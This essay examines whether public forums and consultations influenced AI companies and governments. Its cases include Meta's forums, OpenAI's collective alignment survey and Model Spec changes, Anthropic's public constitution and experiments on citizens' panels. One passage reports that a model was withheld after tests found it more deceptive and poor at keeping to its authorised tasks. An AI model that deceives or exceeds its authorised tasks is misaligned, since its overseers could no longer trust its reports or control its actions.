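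A later decision by Meta was a harder test of the participants' conditions. In October 2025 the company announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see. The change took effect that December in most countries. Meta told users in advance, which met the condition that they be informed, but it did not let them opt out, and the 2024 participants had also wanted users to have control. However, the participants had been discussing how an agent could serve users better, and the forum's published question did not cover advertising, so Meta's decision did not contradict a clear result.

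### Six companies and one forum on AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, such as booking a trip, instead of only answering questions. In November 2025 Stanford held a forum on agents for Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* summarises what the 503 participants in the United States and India concluded.

Participants were comfortable with agents automating repetitive or low-risk tasks but cautious about complex medical or financial ones. They became more willing to let an agent act alone if it protected their privacy and asked for final approval. They consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred agents adapted to their culture, but wanted to describe that culture themselves rather than have the agent infer it from their location or language.

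Meta mentions no product that any of the six companies changed because of the forum, and no promise by any of them to respond to the findings. It calls the forum a possible "blueprint" for further discussion.

Even if the companies' products came to match the forum's findings, most of the findings would be poor evidence that the forum had influenced the products. For example, developers had already thought of asking users for approval. OpenAI launched an agent called Operator in January 2025, ten months before the forum, and made it ask users to confirm before it placed an order. If PayPal or DoorDash now does the same, it may be following normal practice or protecting itself against complaints about unwanted purchases.

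The finding about culture is a better test. Companies can easily infer a user's culture from a phone's language and location, and asking takes more effort, so few would start asking without a reason. Outsiders can also check whether a product asks or guesses. If several of the six companies switched from guessing to asking, and had planned before November 2025 to keep guessing, the forum would be a plausible cause.

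There is a good argument for involving several companies at once. A company that makes its agent ask for approval at every step may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless its competitors accept the same rule. But attending a forum together doesn't commit the six companies to agree on a rule or keep to it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all make widely used agents, were not among the six, so even an agreement that all six kept would have left out important competitors.

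### OpenAI's survey on how its models should behave

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. After giving grants to ten outside teams in 2023, it set up an internal team to work on public input. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said the company wanted much broader input in future. OpenAI published the results of a fuller exercise that August.

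OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each judged answers to between 5 and 20 chatbot requests. OpenAI invented the requests, on subjects about which reasonable people might disagree. For each request, a model wrote three answers to represent different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o, an existing OpenAI model, wrote a fourth. Participants ranked the four answers, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

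Participants did all this individually, without hearing one another's reasons or questioning an expert, so the exercise was a survey rather than a forum in the sense used for the other cases. It still belongs with them because it served the same purpose and OpenAI disclosed more than Meta has about what happened to the results.

#### From rankings to rules

Participants never read the Model Spec, so OpenAI compared their preferences with it indirectly. It gave the Spec to an AI model and had the model rank the same four answers that participants had ranked, in the order the rules seemed to require. Where participants' rankings differed most from the model's, OpenAI looked for a rule it might change.

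It tried two methods of drafting changes. In the automated one, a model examined the disagreements, proposed new wording, and checked whether the ranking based on that wording came closer to the participants'. Wording that increased agreement went forward. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported each one.

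The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. One was that participants would probably want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs that someone is suicidal. But a researcher can't read everything if many more people take part, so OpenAI wants to improve the automated method.

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, considering them alongside safety policy, practical limits and changes already under way. The company did not show participants the final proposals. It acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted what they meant, and that people may find the outcome of a largely automated process harder to accept.

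#### What 80% agreement means

Participants agreed with the Spec-based ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The figure measures participants' agreement with one model's reading of OpenAI's rules, which is narrower than public approval of the rules. OpenAI says another model might read them differently. The company had also trained that model on data about human preferences, so it may have ranked some answers highly because people tend to like them, not because the rules required it. That would raise agreement even if the rules contributed little to it.

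The 80% also depends on the requests OpenAI chose. It would presumably have been lower if they had all been about sex and politics, and higher if they had all been about spelling. And if OpenAI counted agreement by comparing answers two at a time, random guessing would be right half the time.

#### The change OpenAI made

The clearest result concerns political persuasion. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the wording of the rule before and after the survey. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new one allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies whatever the subject, including a specific politician or party.

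OpenAI put the new wording into the Spec, as it had promised. The version of 27 October 2025 also includes an example in which a user asks for a speech on why "Candidate X" is the best choice in an election, and the model is expected to write it (OpenAI, 2025).

This counts as traced because OpenAI has described how it got from participants' rankings to the new text, and anyone can read both versions. The change is also very small. OpenAI distinguishes between clarifying a principle and changing one, and this was a clarification. The old rule already permitted general persuasion, so a model that applied it correctly would have written the speech anyway. OpenAI has not shown how often ChatGPT answered differently afterwards.

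The company also said public input would have less effect on its most important rules. The Spec ranks its rules by authority, and users and developers can override the lower ones but not those at the top. The rule on political manipulation is at the highest level. The survey helped OpenAI word that rule more clearly but did not change what it forbids.

Two other passages in the October version resemble what participants wanted. The first is an instruction for models to respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent, an issue the researcher had noticed in the survey. On 26 August 2025, the day before OpenAI published its results, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI also said in October that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts. Either the lawsuit or the work with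 experts would be enough to explain the passage without the survey. The second is an example in which a model may criticise "conversion therapy" as unscientific. It fits participants' disagreement with the Spec about pseudoscience, but nothing else connects it to the survey.

#### Two requests OpenAI did not grant

Many participants wanted ChatGPT to write political messages tailored to particular people. OpenAI refused because someone might use ChatGPT to target huge numbers of voters individually. Under the October rules, a model should decline to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, though it may offer a persuasive letter that isn't tailored to him.

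This was a reasonable decision, because a single tailored letter looks harmless and the danger comes from millions of them. Participants saw one request at a time and had little reason to think about scale. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) makes a similar point about safety issues that people may not fully consider during a short ranking exercise. But OpenAI designed the exercise and could have told participants about the risk of mass targeting. They might then have changed their minds. If they had still wanted tailored messages, the company would have found their view harder to set aside.

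A large share of participants also supported letting adults use ChatGPT for erotica. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and product work first. The company later went ahead and then backed out, which makes this a good test of how much the survey mattered.

OpenAI had been considering the idea well before the survey. According to OpenAI, many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024, and the company was exploring how to offer one. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that erotica for adults would arrive in December. OpenAI postponed it to early 2026, and in March shelved it with no new date. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the reasons, largely from reporting by the Financial Times:

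- Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of illegal acts, which were hard to filter out.
- The system for estimating users' ages was wrong about one time in ten.
- Outside advisers warned that users might form unhealthy emotional attachments, with serious effects on their mental health.
- Some staff doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission.
- Some investors thought it risked OpenAI's reputation for little profit.

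The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. The participants' support did not save the feature, and it probably had little influence on the original announcement either. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI pointed out that the survey had not asked people to weigh erotica against children's safety or emotional dependence, which were among the issues that later stopped the plan. A forum with time to discuss these issues might have warned OpenAI before Altman announced anything, although it could not have shown how accurate the company's age checks would be.

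#### What came after the survey

In January 2026 OpenAI published more of the data. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) turned the participants' criteria into scoring guides for 986 requests. For example, an answer about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy scores higher if it cites real trials and gives arguments on both sides.

They then tested the guides on new answers with 982 people, most of whom had taken part in the original survey. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The guides were better at predicting the group's average ranking, with about three in four comparisons correct. The gap would be expected if individuals disagree a lot, and it is a reason to be careful with claims about what "the public" wants from a chatbot. The shorter version of each guide keeps at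 most four popular and compatible criteria, so it tends to leave out minority views, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge.

OpenAI stresses that the criteria are the participants', not its own. Publishing them lets outsiders test whether new models come closer to what participants wanted, though it does not commit OpenAI to anything. Meta has offered nothing comparable for mute assist.

OpenAI staff still decide what goes into the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. The survey is one of several sources of feedback, including comment forms and public criticism.

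In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a much larger revision, which organised the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the revision with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

### Anthropic's public principles

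Anthropic tried something similar two years earlier, in 2023, with the Collective Intelligence Project. The company trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for such a list and voted on each other's, without discussing them face to face. About half of the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's own.

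Anthropic then trained one experimental model on the public's list and another on its own list to find out what difference public input would make. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias, but customers never used it.

In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added one principle from the public list to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The principle is that the models should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. This change also counts as traced, based on Anthropic's own account. Anthropic chose the principle itself from the dozens on the list.

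Anthropic replaced the list in January 2026 with a much longer constitution that explains its reasoning. The company said it had sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. It did not describe the new document as the result of another public vote.

### Questions that no forum was given

The published questions for Meta's forums are mostly about how a product should work, such as how agents should interact with users or which principles should guide a chatbot. None is about whether Meta should launch, delay or withdraw a product. OpenAI's survey covered what a model should say in reply to particular requests, and Anthropic's covered the principles a model should follow. In each case the company had already decided to build the model and let people use it.

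This is partly because Meta requires a forum's topic to be important and difficult, and to affect a whole area of governance and "not just a single product". The last condition makes some sense because the results of a forum on chatbots in general can apply to many products over several years. But a launch decision is nearly always about a single product, so the condition tends to exclude the decisions that would cost Meta most to change. Meta also has not held a Community Forum on broader questions that would meet the condition, such as whether to end professional fact-checking in the United States.

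In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in internal safety tests, and Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said so publicly. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

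Cancelling a release is a far bigger change than rewording a rule on political speeches, and there is no sign that any public forum played a part in the cancellation. The people who made the decision had the test results, understood them and had the power to stop the release. A panel of lay people would have started with none of these. Companies also have good reason not to share such results widely, since a detailed account of how a model misbehaves could help someone misuse it. A forum that takes months to organise is also of little use for a decision due in two weeks.

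These are good arguments against asking a forum to approve each model, but they don't apply to setting the standards. Somebody at OpenAI had to decide how much deception in a test is too much, and whether a model that is very useful to scientists should have to meet a less strict standard than one that mostly writes advertisements. Engineers can measure how often a model deceives people, but that doesn't determine how much risk the public should accept. A company could ask a forum these questions a year in advance, without revealing anything about a particular model, and then apply the answers to whatever it builds.

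Users sometimes influence decisions about whole models, though not through forums. In August 2025, three weeks before it published its survey, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Many customers were attached to the old model and complained loudly, and within days the company restored it for paying users. The customers who complained were self-selected, as Facebook's voters had been, but they could cancel their subscriptions.

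In OpenAI's survey, the two requests that the company did not grant were for fewer restrictions on political messages and on erotica. On these points participants were less cautious than the company, although critics of company forums often assume that the public would be more cautious if it could decide about releases. The participants had not heard the arguments against their requests. A forum that heard both sides might have told OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, or it might have asked why the company would not let adults decide for themselves.

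## Can a forum that changes nothing still win acceptance for its host?

A forum can win acceptance for its host without changing anything if it recommends what the host was going to do anyway. In survey experiments, people who dislike a decision accept it more readily if they hear that a panel of ordinary citizens supported it. When the decision-maker overrules the panel, most of this added acceptance disappears, and in one experiment the government ended up with less support than if it had never asked. These experiments concern governments, and there is much less evidence about companies.

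### How a forum could produce acceptance

The host's greatest advantage is writing the question. Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science who helped write the Lancaster study that Unilever sponsored, has long argued that officials define a controversy as one about risk and then treat other objections as confusion about risk. Goven (2006) points out in *Dialogue, governance, and biotechnology* that governments invited people to a dialogue while insisting that the country needed biotechnology to stay competitive, even though research had consistently found that people worried about who controlled the technology, whether profit was driving research and whether regulators could stand up to large companies. Participants can agree on conditions for using a technology, and the host can present this as agreement to the technology itself.

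This account is convincing for forums that exclude the main objection, as the German dialogue on weedkiller-tolerant crops did. But a narrow question isn't always a trick. The British research council that asked people to compare six uses of nanotechnology gave them more influence than the NanoJury had, though the NanoJury's remit was much wider.

Organisers also decide who counts as the public. In *Government by Elicitation*, Lezaun and Soneryd (2006) compare *GM Nation?* with a Swedish forum on the risks of mobile phones, and notice that organisers separate "stakeholders", who already have a view, from a "general public" that seems to have none. People who have shown no interest in an issue then become the most valued participants, even though the exercise is supposed to widen political participation. A host can set aside the objections of a campaigner who has studied the subject for ten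 years on the grounds that the campaigner is not typical.

However, hosts do not always prefer uninvolved people, since the Swedish forum consisted mainly of workshops for stakeholders. There can also be a good reason to recruit uninvolved people, because the open meetings of *GM Nation?* probably exaggerated how strongly the public objected to GM crops. Goven worries about almost the opposite problem, that stakeholder dialogue reduces the public to one interest among many, alongside companies with far more money.

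Taking part may also soften opponents. Levidow argues that the European biotechnology forums drew political opponents into a technical discussion of risk. Charles Thorpe and Jane Gregory went further in 2010, arguing that public engagement absorbs opposition and helps prepare a market for new technology. There is some evidence for this, as members of the chemical plants' advisory panels often became more sympathetic to the company. But organised groups can walk out, as the German environmentalists did, and four years of talks at Unilever did not prevent a protest over its soya meal.

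Most people never attend a forum, so a host that wants wide acceptance has to rely on publicity. Goven describes how officials stopped blaming opposition on the public's lack of knowledge and began blaming it on a lack of trust. On this view, hearing that the government is listening should make people trust it more. Researchers can test this by telling people about a forum and asking what they think of the decision that followed.

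### What happens when people hear about a forum

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, ran such an experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland. Each respondent read about an imaginary political decision that went against the policy they had said they preferred, because people who get what they want tend to accept a decision no matter who made it. The researchers randomly told respondents that either parliament or the voters in a referendum had made the decision. Some also read that a panel of randomly selected citizens had deliberated on the issue beforehand, and that the decision either followed or went against its advice. The researchers then measured how fair respondents thought the process was and whether they would accept the result.

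Respondents thought the process was fairer, and were more willing to accept the decision, when a panel had taken part, but these benefits largely depended on the decision following the panel's advice. Respondents minded just as much when voters overruled the panel as when politicians did, though the researchers had expected them to mind less. The benefits appeared mainly among people with little trust in politics, who are probably the people a host under suspicion most wants to win over.

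Every respondent got a decision they opposed, so if the decision followed the panel's advice, the panel had disagreed with the respondent too. People therefore accepted an unwelcome decision more readily after learning that a group of ordinary citizens was also against them. If the decision went against the panel's advice, the panel had sided with the respondent, who then had an extra reason to feel cheated.

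In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2023) report an online experiment with 3,102 respondents in Belgium. Compared with a decision by elected representatives alone, a panel tended to raise political support when the government adopted all its recommendations, and to lower it when the government did not adopt them. The two experiments differ on whether an ignored panel is worse than no panel, but neither suggests that a host gains much from openly ignoring one.

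Neither experiment tested influence, because respondents learned whether the decision agreed with the panel's advice but not whether the panel had changed the decision. They could not distinguish a government that had listened and changed course from one that had already decided and got the answer it wanted. The critics are therefore right that a host can benefit from a forum with no influence. But the host takes a risk, because participants may ask for something it is unwilling to do. A host that cares only about acceptance has good reason to ask questions where it could accept any answer.

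People do not seem to insist that citizens' panels have real power. Bächtiger's *Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* reports identical experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland, where respondents found panels moderately attractive but were very reluctant to let them decide, though those who had taken part in one were more willing. *How minipublics can help democracy*, by Van Dijk, Pow and Marien, reports that outsiders support a panel more when they see its members as "people like them". A host can therefore gain from choosing participants by lottery even if it keeps every decision for itself.

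These results may be too favourable to forums because, as *Mini-publics, Lack of Representativeness and Legitimacy Beliefs* points out, researchers have tended to study an idealised panel. Real hosts also rarely accept or reject everything. By one count that Germann and colleagues cite, the French government rejected 53% of its climate assembly's recommendations and changed or weakened another 37%.

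### Would it work for a company?

The Irish and Belgian respondents were judging governments, which have some claim to decide because people elected them. Lazar (2024), in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, argues that online platforms have no such claim, and that their advisory councils and oversight boards "lack any democratic authority". A forum might help a company more than a government, because users otherwise have almost no say. But it might help less, because people may assume the company chose the participants to get the answer it wanted.

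In the closest experiment on a platform, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Christina Pan and colleagues showed American Facebook users moderation decisions about individual posts. They randomly attributed the decisions to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Respondents considered the experts more legitimate than the jury or the algorithm, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had made it. This suggests that a lay panel would do little to make an unpopular rule acceptable, although judging a post is different from deliberating about a policy for a weekend.

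Companies also have more control over what outsiders know. In the experiments, the researchers told participants whether the decision-maker had followed the panel's advice. Most users would learn this from the company, if at all. Meta's statement that it is implementing or exploring 80% of its Oversight Board's recommendations may therefore help its reputation as much as carrying out all of them would, at least until someone checks which ones it has carried out.

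### Why participants in Meta's forum became more positive about AI

Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots may have had a more direct effect on opinion, because participants approved of AI more at the end than at the beginning. Chang and colleagues give these figures for the share who thought AI had a positive impact:

| Country | Increase in percentage points | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 8.8 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
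| Germany | 4.6 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| United States | 4.6 | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| Brazil | 4.1 | 77.6% | 81.7% |

All four increases are statistically significant but not large. In the United States, the net change was about 18 people out of 393. Stanford's report lists the change among four key takeaways, under the statement that a majority in each country thought AI had a positive impact. In the United States, that was true only after the forum.

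This result is useful publicity for a company that sells AI. Approval of AI in general isn't approval of Meta, but critics might understandably suspect that the forum had worked as advertising.

Some participants learned about AI by using it. The share who had tried ChatGPT or a similar chatbot rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country, so about one participant in ten seems to have used one for the first time between the two surveys. Trying a product is a sensible way to form an opinion of it, and it is also what Thorpe and Gregory would expect of an exercise that helps to create a market.

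In Spain and the United States, participants' agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 points. One-sided persuasion would be unlikely to make people more aware of such a fault.

The organisers took the usual precautions against persuasion in a deliberative poll: a balanced briefing, competing experts and a control group of 1,108 people who did not deliberate.

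The comparison with the control group supports the organisers on the policy proposals. It covers 36 proposals in each of four countries, and in 30 of these 144 cases the change in participants' views differed significantly from the change in the control group's. Chance alone would produce about seven such cases. Some of the changes were inconvenient for AI companies. On a scale from 0 to 10, support for letting chatbots use a person's past conversations without telling them fell by 1.1 points in Brazil, 0.6 in the United States and 0.5 in Spain, relative to the control group. Support for letting chatbots use those conversations if people knew about it and could delete their history rose by between 0.5 and 1 point in the same countries.

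German participants became 0.6 points more favourable, relative to the control group, to letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots, though on average they still opposed it. People seem to have responded to the details of each proposal.

Chang and colleagues add that the opinions that did not change also deserve attention, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. On most proposals the forum did not measurably change participants' opinions, which is a good reason to doubt that it talked them into their views.

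The rise in general approval of AI is harder to interpret because the published comparison with the control group covers the policy proposals but not this question. News about AI or answering the same survey twice could explain some of the rise. The participants may also have been unusually open to AI, since only 39% of the people invited took part, whereas 74% of the control group completed the second survey.

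Even a balanced briefing on each proposal could have made people more positive about AI overall. The proposals were all about how chatbots should behave, so participants spent a weekend thinking about what chatbots might do for their users. In a fair debate about where to build an airport, people may likewise get used to the idea of having one. But deliberation doesn't always make people more positive about a technology. Participants in the American forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement became more worried as they learned more.

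The evidence therefore suggests that participants really deliberated on the specific proposals, but it can't show how much of the general increase came from learning and how much from the choice of subject. Stanford could help separate the two by publishing the control group's answers to the same question, if that group was asked it. A stronger test would have a consumer group write the briefing for a random half of the participants and compare the two halves' results.

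### The beryllium industry's panel

A company can also use outside advice to persuade a regulator to wait. Officials find it harder to defend an expensive rule while respected experts say the evidence is uncertain. The unions and campaigners who rejected DuPont's nanotechnology framework similarly feared that a voluntary scheme would weaken the case for legislation.

The beryllium industry's scientific advisory committee was a panel of this kind. Beryllium is a light, strong metal used in nuclear weapons, aircraft and electronics, and workers who breathe its dust can develop lung cancer or chronic beryllium disease, which is incurable. *Occupational Exposure to Beryllium* (2017), by the federal workplace safety agency OSHA, traces the American exposure limit of 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 1949. OSHA adopted that limit in 1971 and proposed stricter protection in 1975, but did not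 complete the rule.

In 1993 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified beryllium as a human carcinogen. The industry's committee disputed the classification in a medical journal in 1997. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran OSHA, argued in *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) that the industry had used scientists to create uncertainty and delay a stricter exposure limit.

OSHA finally cut the limit to 0.2 micrograms in January 2017. It estimated that the new rule, once fully in effect, would prevent 90 deaths and 46 new cases of chronic beryllium disease a year, so even a short delay was serious.

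The committee may have made it easier for officials to do nothing, but it can't explain most of the delay, because the rule had already been stalled for about twenty years when the committee's paper appeared. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, reports that the Defense and Energy departments had fiercely opposed the 1975 proposal along with the industry, and that the next four presidents' administrations did not make it a priority. The committee also failed to settle the scientific question in the industry's favour. A US government programme listed beryllium as a known human carcinogen in 2002, and OSHA counted lung cancer among the reasons for its rule.

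Brush Wellman, the largest beryllium producer, later took a very different approach. By the late 2000s the company, now called Materion, wanted OSHA to set a new standard. It spent two years negotiating the full text of a proposed standard with the United Steelworkers, which represented many of the exposed workers and had been asking for stricter rules since the 1970s. They sent it to OSHA in February 2012. OSHA's own proposal, published in August 2015, was "substantially similar", according to The Pump Handle.

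The joint text did not speed up rulemaking as much as its drafters hoped, and OSHA might have proposed much the same rule without it, since Michaels was already running the agency. But it showed that the main producer and a union representing exposed workers could both accept strict limits. OSHA was also free to go further, and its final rule covered shipyards and construction, which its 2015 proposal had left out.

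### Earned and manufactured acceptance

Hosts are entitled to want acceptance, because no procedure can give everyone the result they want, and a government that had to force every loser to comply would be expensive and unpleasant to live under. Germann and colleagues draw on research suggesting that people often feel obliged to accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. If a forum's participants hear the best case against a plan and still support it, the plan's opponents have a reason to accept it, even if the plan does not change.

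A forum can be useful even if it changes nothing, but its approval means little unless participants could have considered the main objections and publicly rejected the plan. Similarly, a financial audit that finds no errors is useful only if the auditors could have found one and reported it. A well-run discussion is not enough. Goven argues that anyone assessing a dialogue should first establish what it is for, because a sound method can serve almost any purpose.

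If a forum has earned acceptance for its host, that acceptance should also last when people learn what the company did before and after the forum. A researcher could test this by telling one group of people that 1,545 members of the public discussed chatbots for a weekend and accepted human-like ones as long as users are informed. A second group would hear the same, and also learn that Meta had launched 28 AI characters a few weeks earlier and has not named any product change that came out of the forum. If both groups think equally well of Meta's decision to offer such characters, the forum's support still counts with people who know these facts. If approval is much lower in the second group, Meta's gain depended on people not knowing them. A company could run this experiment for far less than the cost of a forum.

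*Justification, Critique and Deliberative Legitimacy* argues that legitimacy requires citizens to demand reasons from those in power, and that citizens' panels can sideline these demands because the panels are useful to the authorities. On this view, even an honest forum can do harm if its host treats it as a substitute for answering critics. The danger is greatest when the host has recruited every participant. Materion, by contrast, worked with the Steelworkers, a union with its own members and experts. If the union had refused to sign, the company would have had no joint proposal to send to OSHA.

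## Which design features went with influence?

No design feature guaranteed that a forum would change anything. Most of the forums with good evidence of influence advised a body that still had a specific decision to make, and asked for something within its means. Often someone inside that body already wanted the same thing. Promises to respond made refusals easier to see, but hosts that made them still refused many requests.

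### What Spanish councils did with 571 proposals

The best statistical evidence comes from local government in Spain. Font, Smith and colleagues (2017) followed 571 proposals from 39 public participation exercises in 25 municipalities in *Cherry-picking participation*. The proposals mostly concerned ordinary municipal business. One plan, for example, included proposals to rebuild a castle and set up a small-business incubator. The researchers picked the exercises at random within categories, to avoid studying only famous successes, and took at most 20 proposals from each. At least three years after each exercise, they used official records and 162 interviews to find out what the council had done.

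The councils carried out 35% of the proposals in full. They carried out just under a third in part or in an altered form, and rejected about as many. The researchers then estimated how much each factor changed a proposal's chance of full implementation if everything else stayed the same:

| Factor | Chance if true | Chance if not |
|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and the responsible officials both fully supported the proposal | 46% | 17% |
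| The proposal challenged existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| It came from a participatory budget, in which residents decide how to spend a set sum | 51% | 30% |

Councils were also about 20 percentage points more likely to reject an expensive proposal than a cheap one. They were almost 20 points less likely to reject a proposal if the exercise had facilitators, outside consultants and good information than if it had none of these. When the researchers separated the three, only good information had a statistically significant effect. A town's size, wealth and experience of public participation made no measurable difference.

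These figures measure what councils did, not how much participants influenced them. Font and colleagues think that many of the successful proposals would have gone ahead even if no participant had asked for them. They also suspect that their results make the councils look better than they were, because the worst-run exercises left no records to study. The effect of internal support may also be overestimated. Officials often gave the researchers their information years later, and those whose council had carried out a proposal may have remembered more support for it than there was.

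Even so, the same pattern appears in company forums. OpenAI reworded a rule that already permitted what participants wanted, and Anthropic chose one principle to adopt from a long public list.

### The OECD's higher figure

The OECD's 2020 tally, based on data analysed by Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, is more encouraging. Authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations in 76% of 55 forums, all of them in 36% and none in 11%.

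The forums without data could change this result substantially. The 76% represents 42 forums that passed the halfway mark. If none of the roughly 230 forums without data in the OECD's collection passed it, the true share would be about 15%, and if all did, about 95%. The tally also can't show whether a host needs the power to act, because every host in it had that power. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė say a robust conclusion would need more data, and they leave open whether authorities picked the cheap and convenient proposals, as the Spanish councils did.

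One of their success stories shows how easily a forum can get too much credit. They report that a 2014 citizens' jury on road safety in South Australia helped reduce deaths and serious injuries by 28% from a 2012 peak. But the jury met two years after that peak, and a comparison with the worst year will usually show an improvement.

### The question and its timing

A forum on a specific, pending decision produces advice that someone can use by a known date. The British research council planning a nanomedicine programme left out automatic implants after lay people objected to them. In 2014 the city of Melbourne asked 43 randomly selected residents about its ten-year, A$5 billion plan. According to Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, the city council accepted 10 of their 11 recommendations and printed them in the residents' own words, along with its reasons. But a host that must decide soon has often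 done most of its thinking already. The Brussels transport panel, for example, met when officials were already drafting the plan.

Changing a plan is usually cheaper before the host has spent money on it. Denmark's parliament left animals out of a gene technology research programme after its first lay panel recommended this. But *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that most attempts to involve people in designing AI systems happen after developers have made the core technical choices. An early forum can also easily have no one to advise. Britain's NanoJury met while nanotechnology was still developing, and nearly two years later it had not received the formal response it was promised. A late forum can still succeed if someone is prepared to reopen the question, as Meta did with its long-standing rule on the word "shaheed".

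Another design feature is whether participants can say no. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the first collective decision about an AI system should be whether to develop it at all for a particular use. Their proposal is theoretical, so it offers no evidence about what companies would do with the answer. At the Vulcan chemical plant in Kansas, an advisory panel could question whether the company should be pumping waste underground, and the company phased out the wells. Participants in *GM Nation?* could also say no, and mostly said "not yet", but ministers approved a genetically modified maize the following spring.

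### Who has to listen, answer or obey

Decision-makers who attend a forum hear the arguments as well as the conclusion, and they can say which changes are practical. Monsanto's directors heard the president of the Rockefeller Foundation ask them to give up sterile seeds, and a few months later the company promised not to sell them. Unilever's staff met campaigners for nearly five years, but the company stopped using modified ingredients only when its customers objected. Attendance probably matters most when the people in the room can approve the change themselves.

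A duty to respond makes the host give reasons, so it is harder to reject a recommendation without any. Under the principles of good practice that Chwalisz lists, an authority should publicly commit to responding or acting in good time, and then report regularly on its progress. Meta, which has promised to answer its Oversight Board's recommendations, accepted the Board's advice on the word "shaheed". But a host can answer every recommendation without changing its plans. Scottish ministers had a legal duty to respond to their climate assembly within six months, and Pfeffer found that none of the assembly's recommendations changed a decision.

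A forum that can make binding decisions doesn't have to persuade its host. When the Oversight Board orders Meta to restore a post, Meta restores it. But hosts tend to limit this power or make it hard to use. The Board decides only a tiny fraction of the appeals it receives, and turnout in Facebook's user votes never came near the level needed to bind the company.

### Three AI consultations and what became of the comments

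Three recent government consultations on AI are the clearest examples of what happens without a proper duty to respond. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared who commented in each and whether officials showed what they had done with the comments. People mostly sent in written views without discussing them, so the consultations involved much less deliberation than a citizens' jury.

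| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | A national AI roadmap |
| Submissions | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Time to comment | Nine weeks | Five weeks | Nine days |
| Time from closing date to government document | Over five months | About four months | Six days |
| What officials showed | Links between some comments and planned actions | That they had asked for comments | A statement that comments had improved the text |

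Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened and did not attach it to the announcement. One respondent had trouble finding it. The final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content, and did not identify any changes that came from the public. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated the relevant ones. Staff could have done this in six days with only 73 responses, but nobody outside the ministry can check whether they did.

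In the United States, the official in charge said in a speech that his agency had "listened to concerns", but didn't say what they were. The agency's report then advised against restricting downloadable models for the time being, as many commenters had wanted. The comments may have influenced that advice even though the agency didn't reply to them, but people who answered some of its 52 detailed sub-questions could not find out whether doing so had been worth their time.

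Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was truly responsive. This seems too harsh on Australia. Its interim response cited individual submissions, and it announced a temporary expert group after people asked for specialist oversight. The government may have been planning the group anyway, but its response at least gave outsiders something to check.

They also criticise all three governments because less than 1% of the population took part, but a citizens' assembly of 100 people would also fall below that threshold. Colombia's mix of respondents is more worrying, since 42 of its 73 responses came from academics and only one from someone classed as a private individual.

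### Money, monitoring and outside pressure

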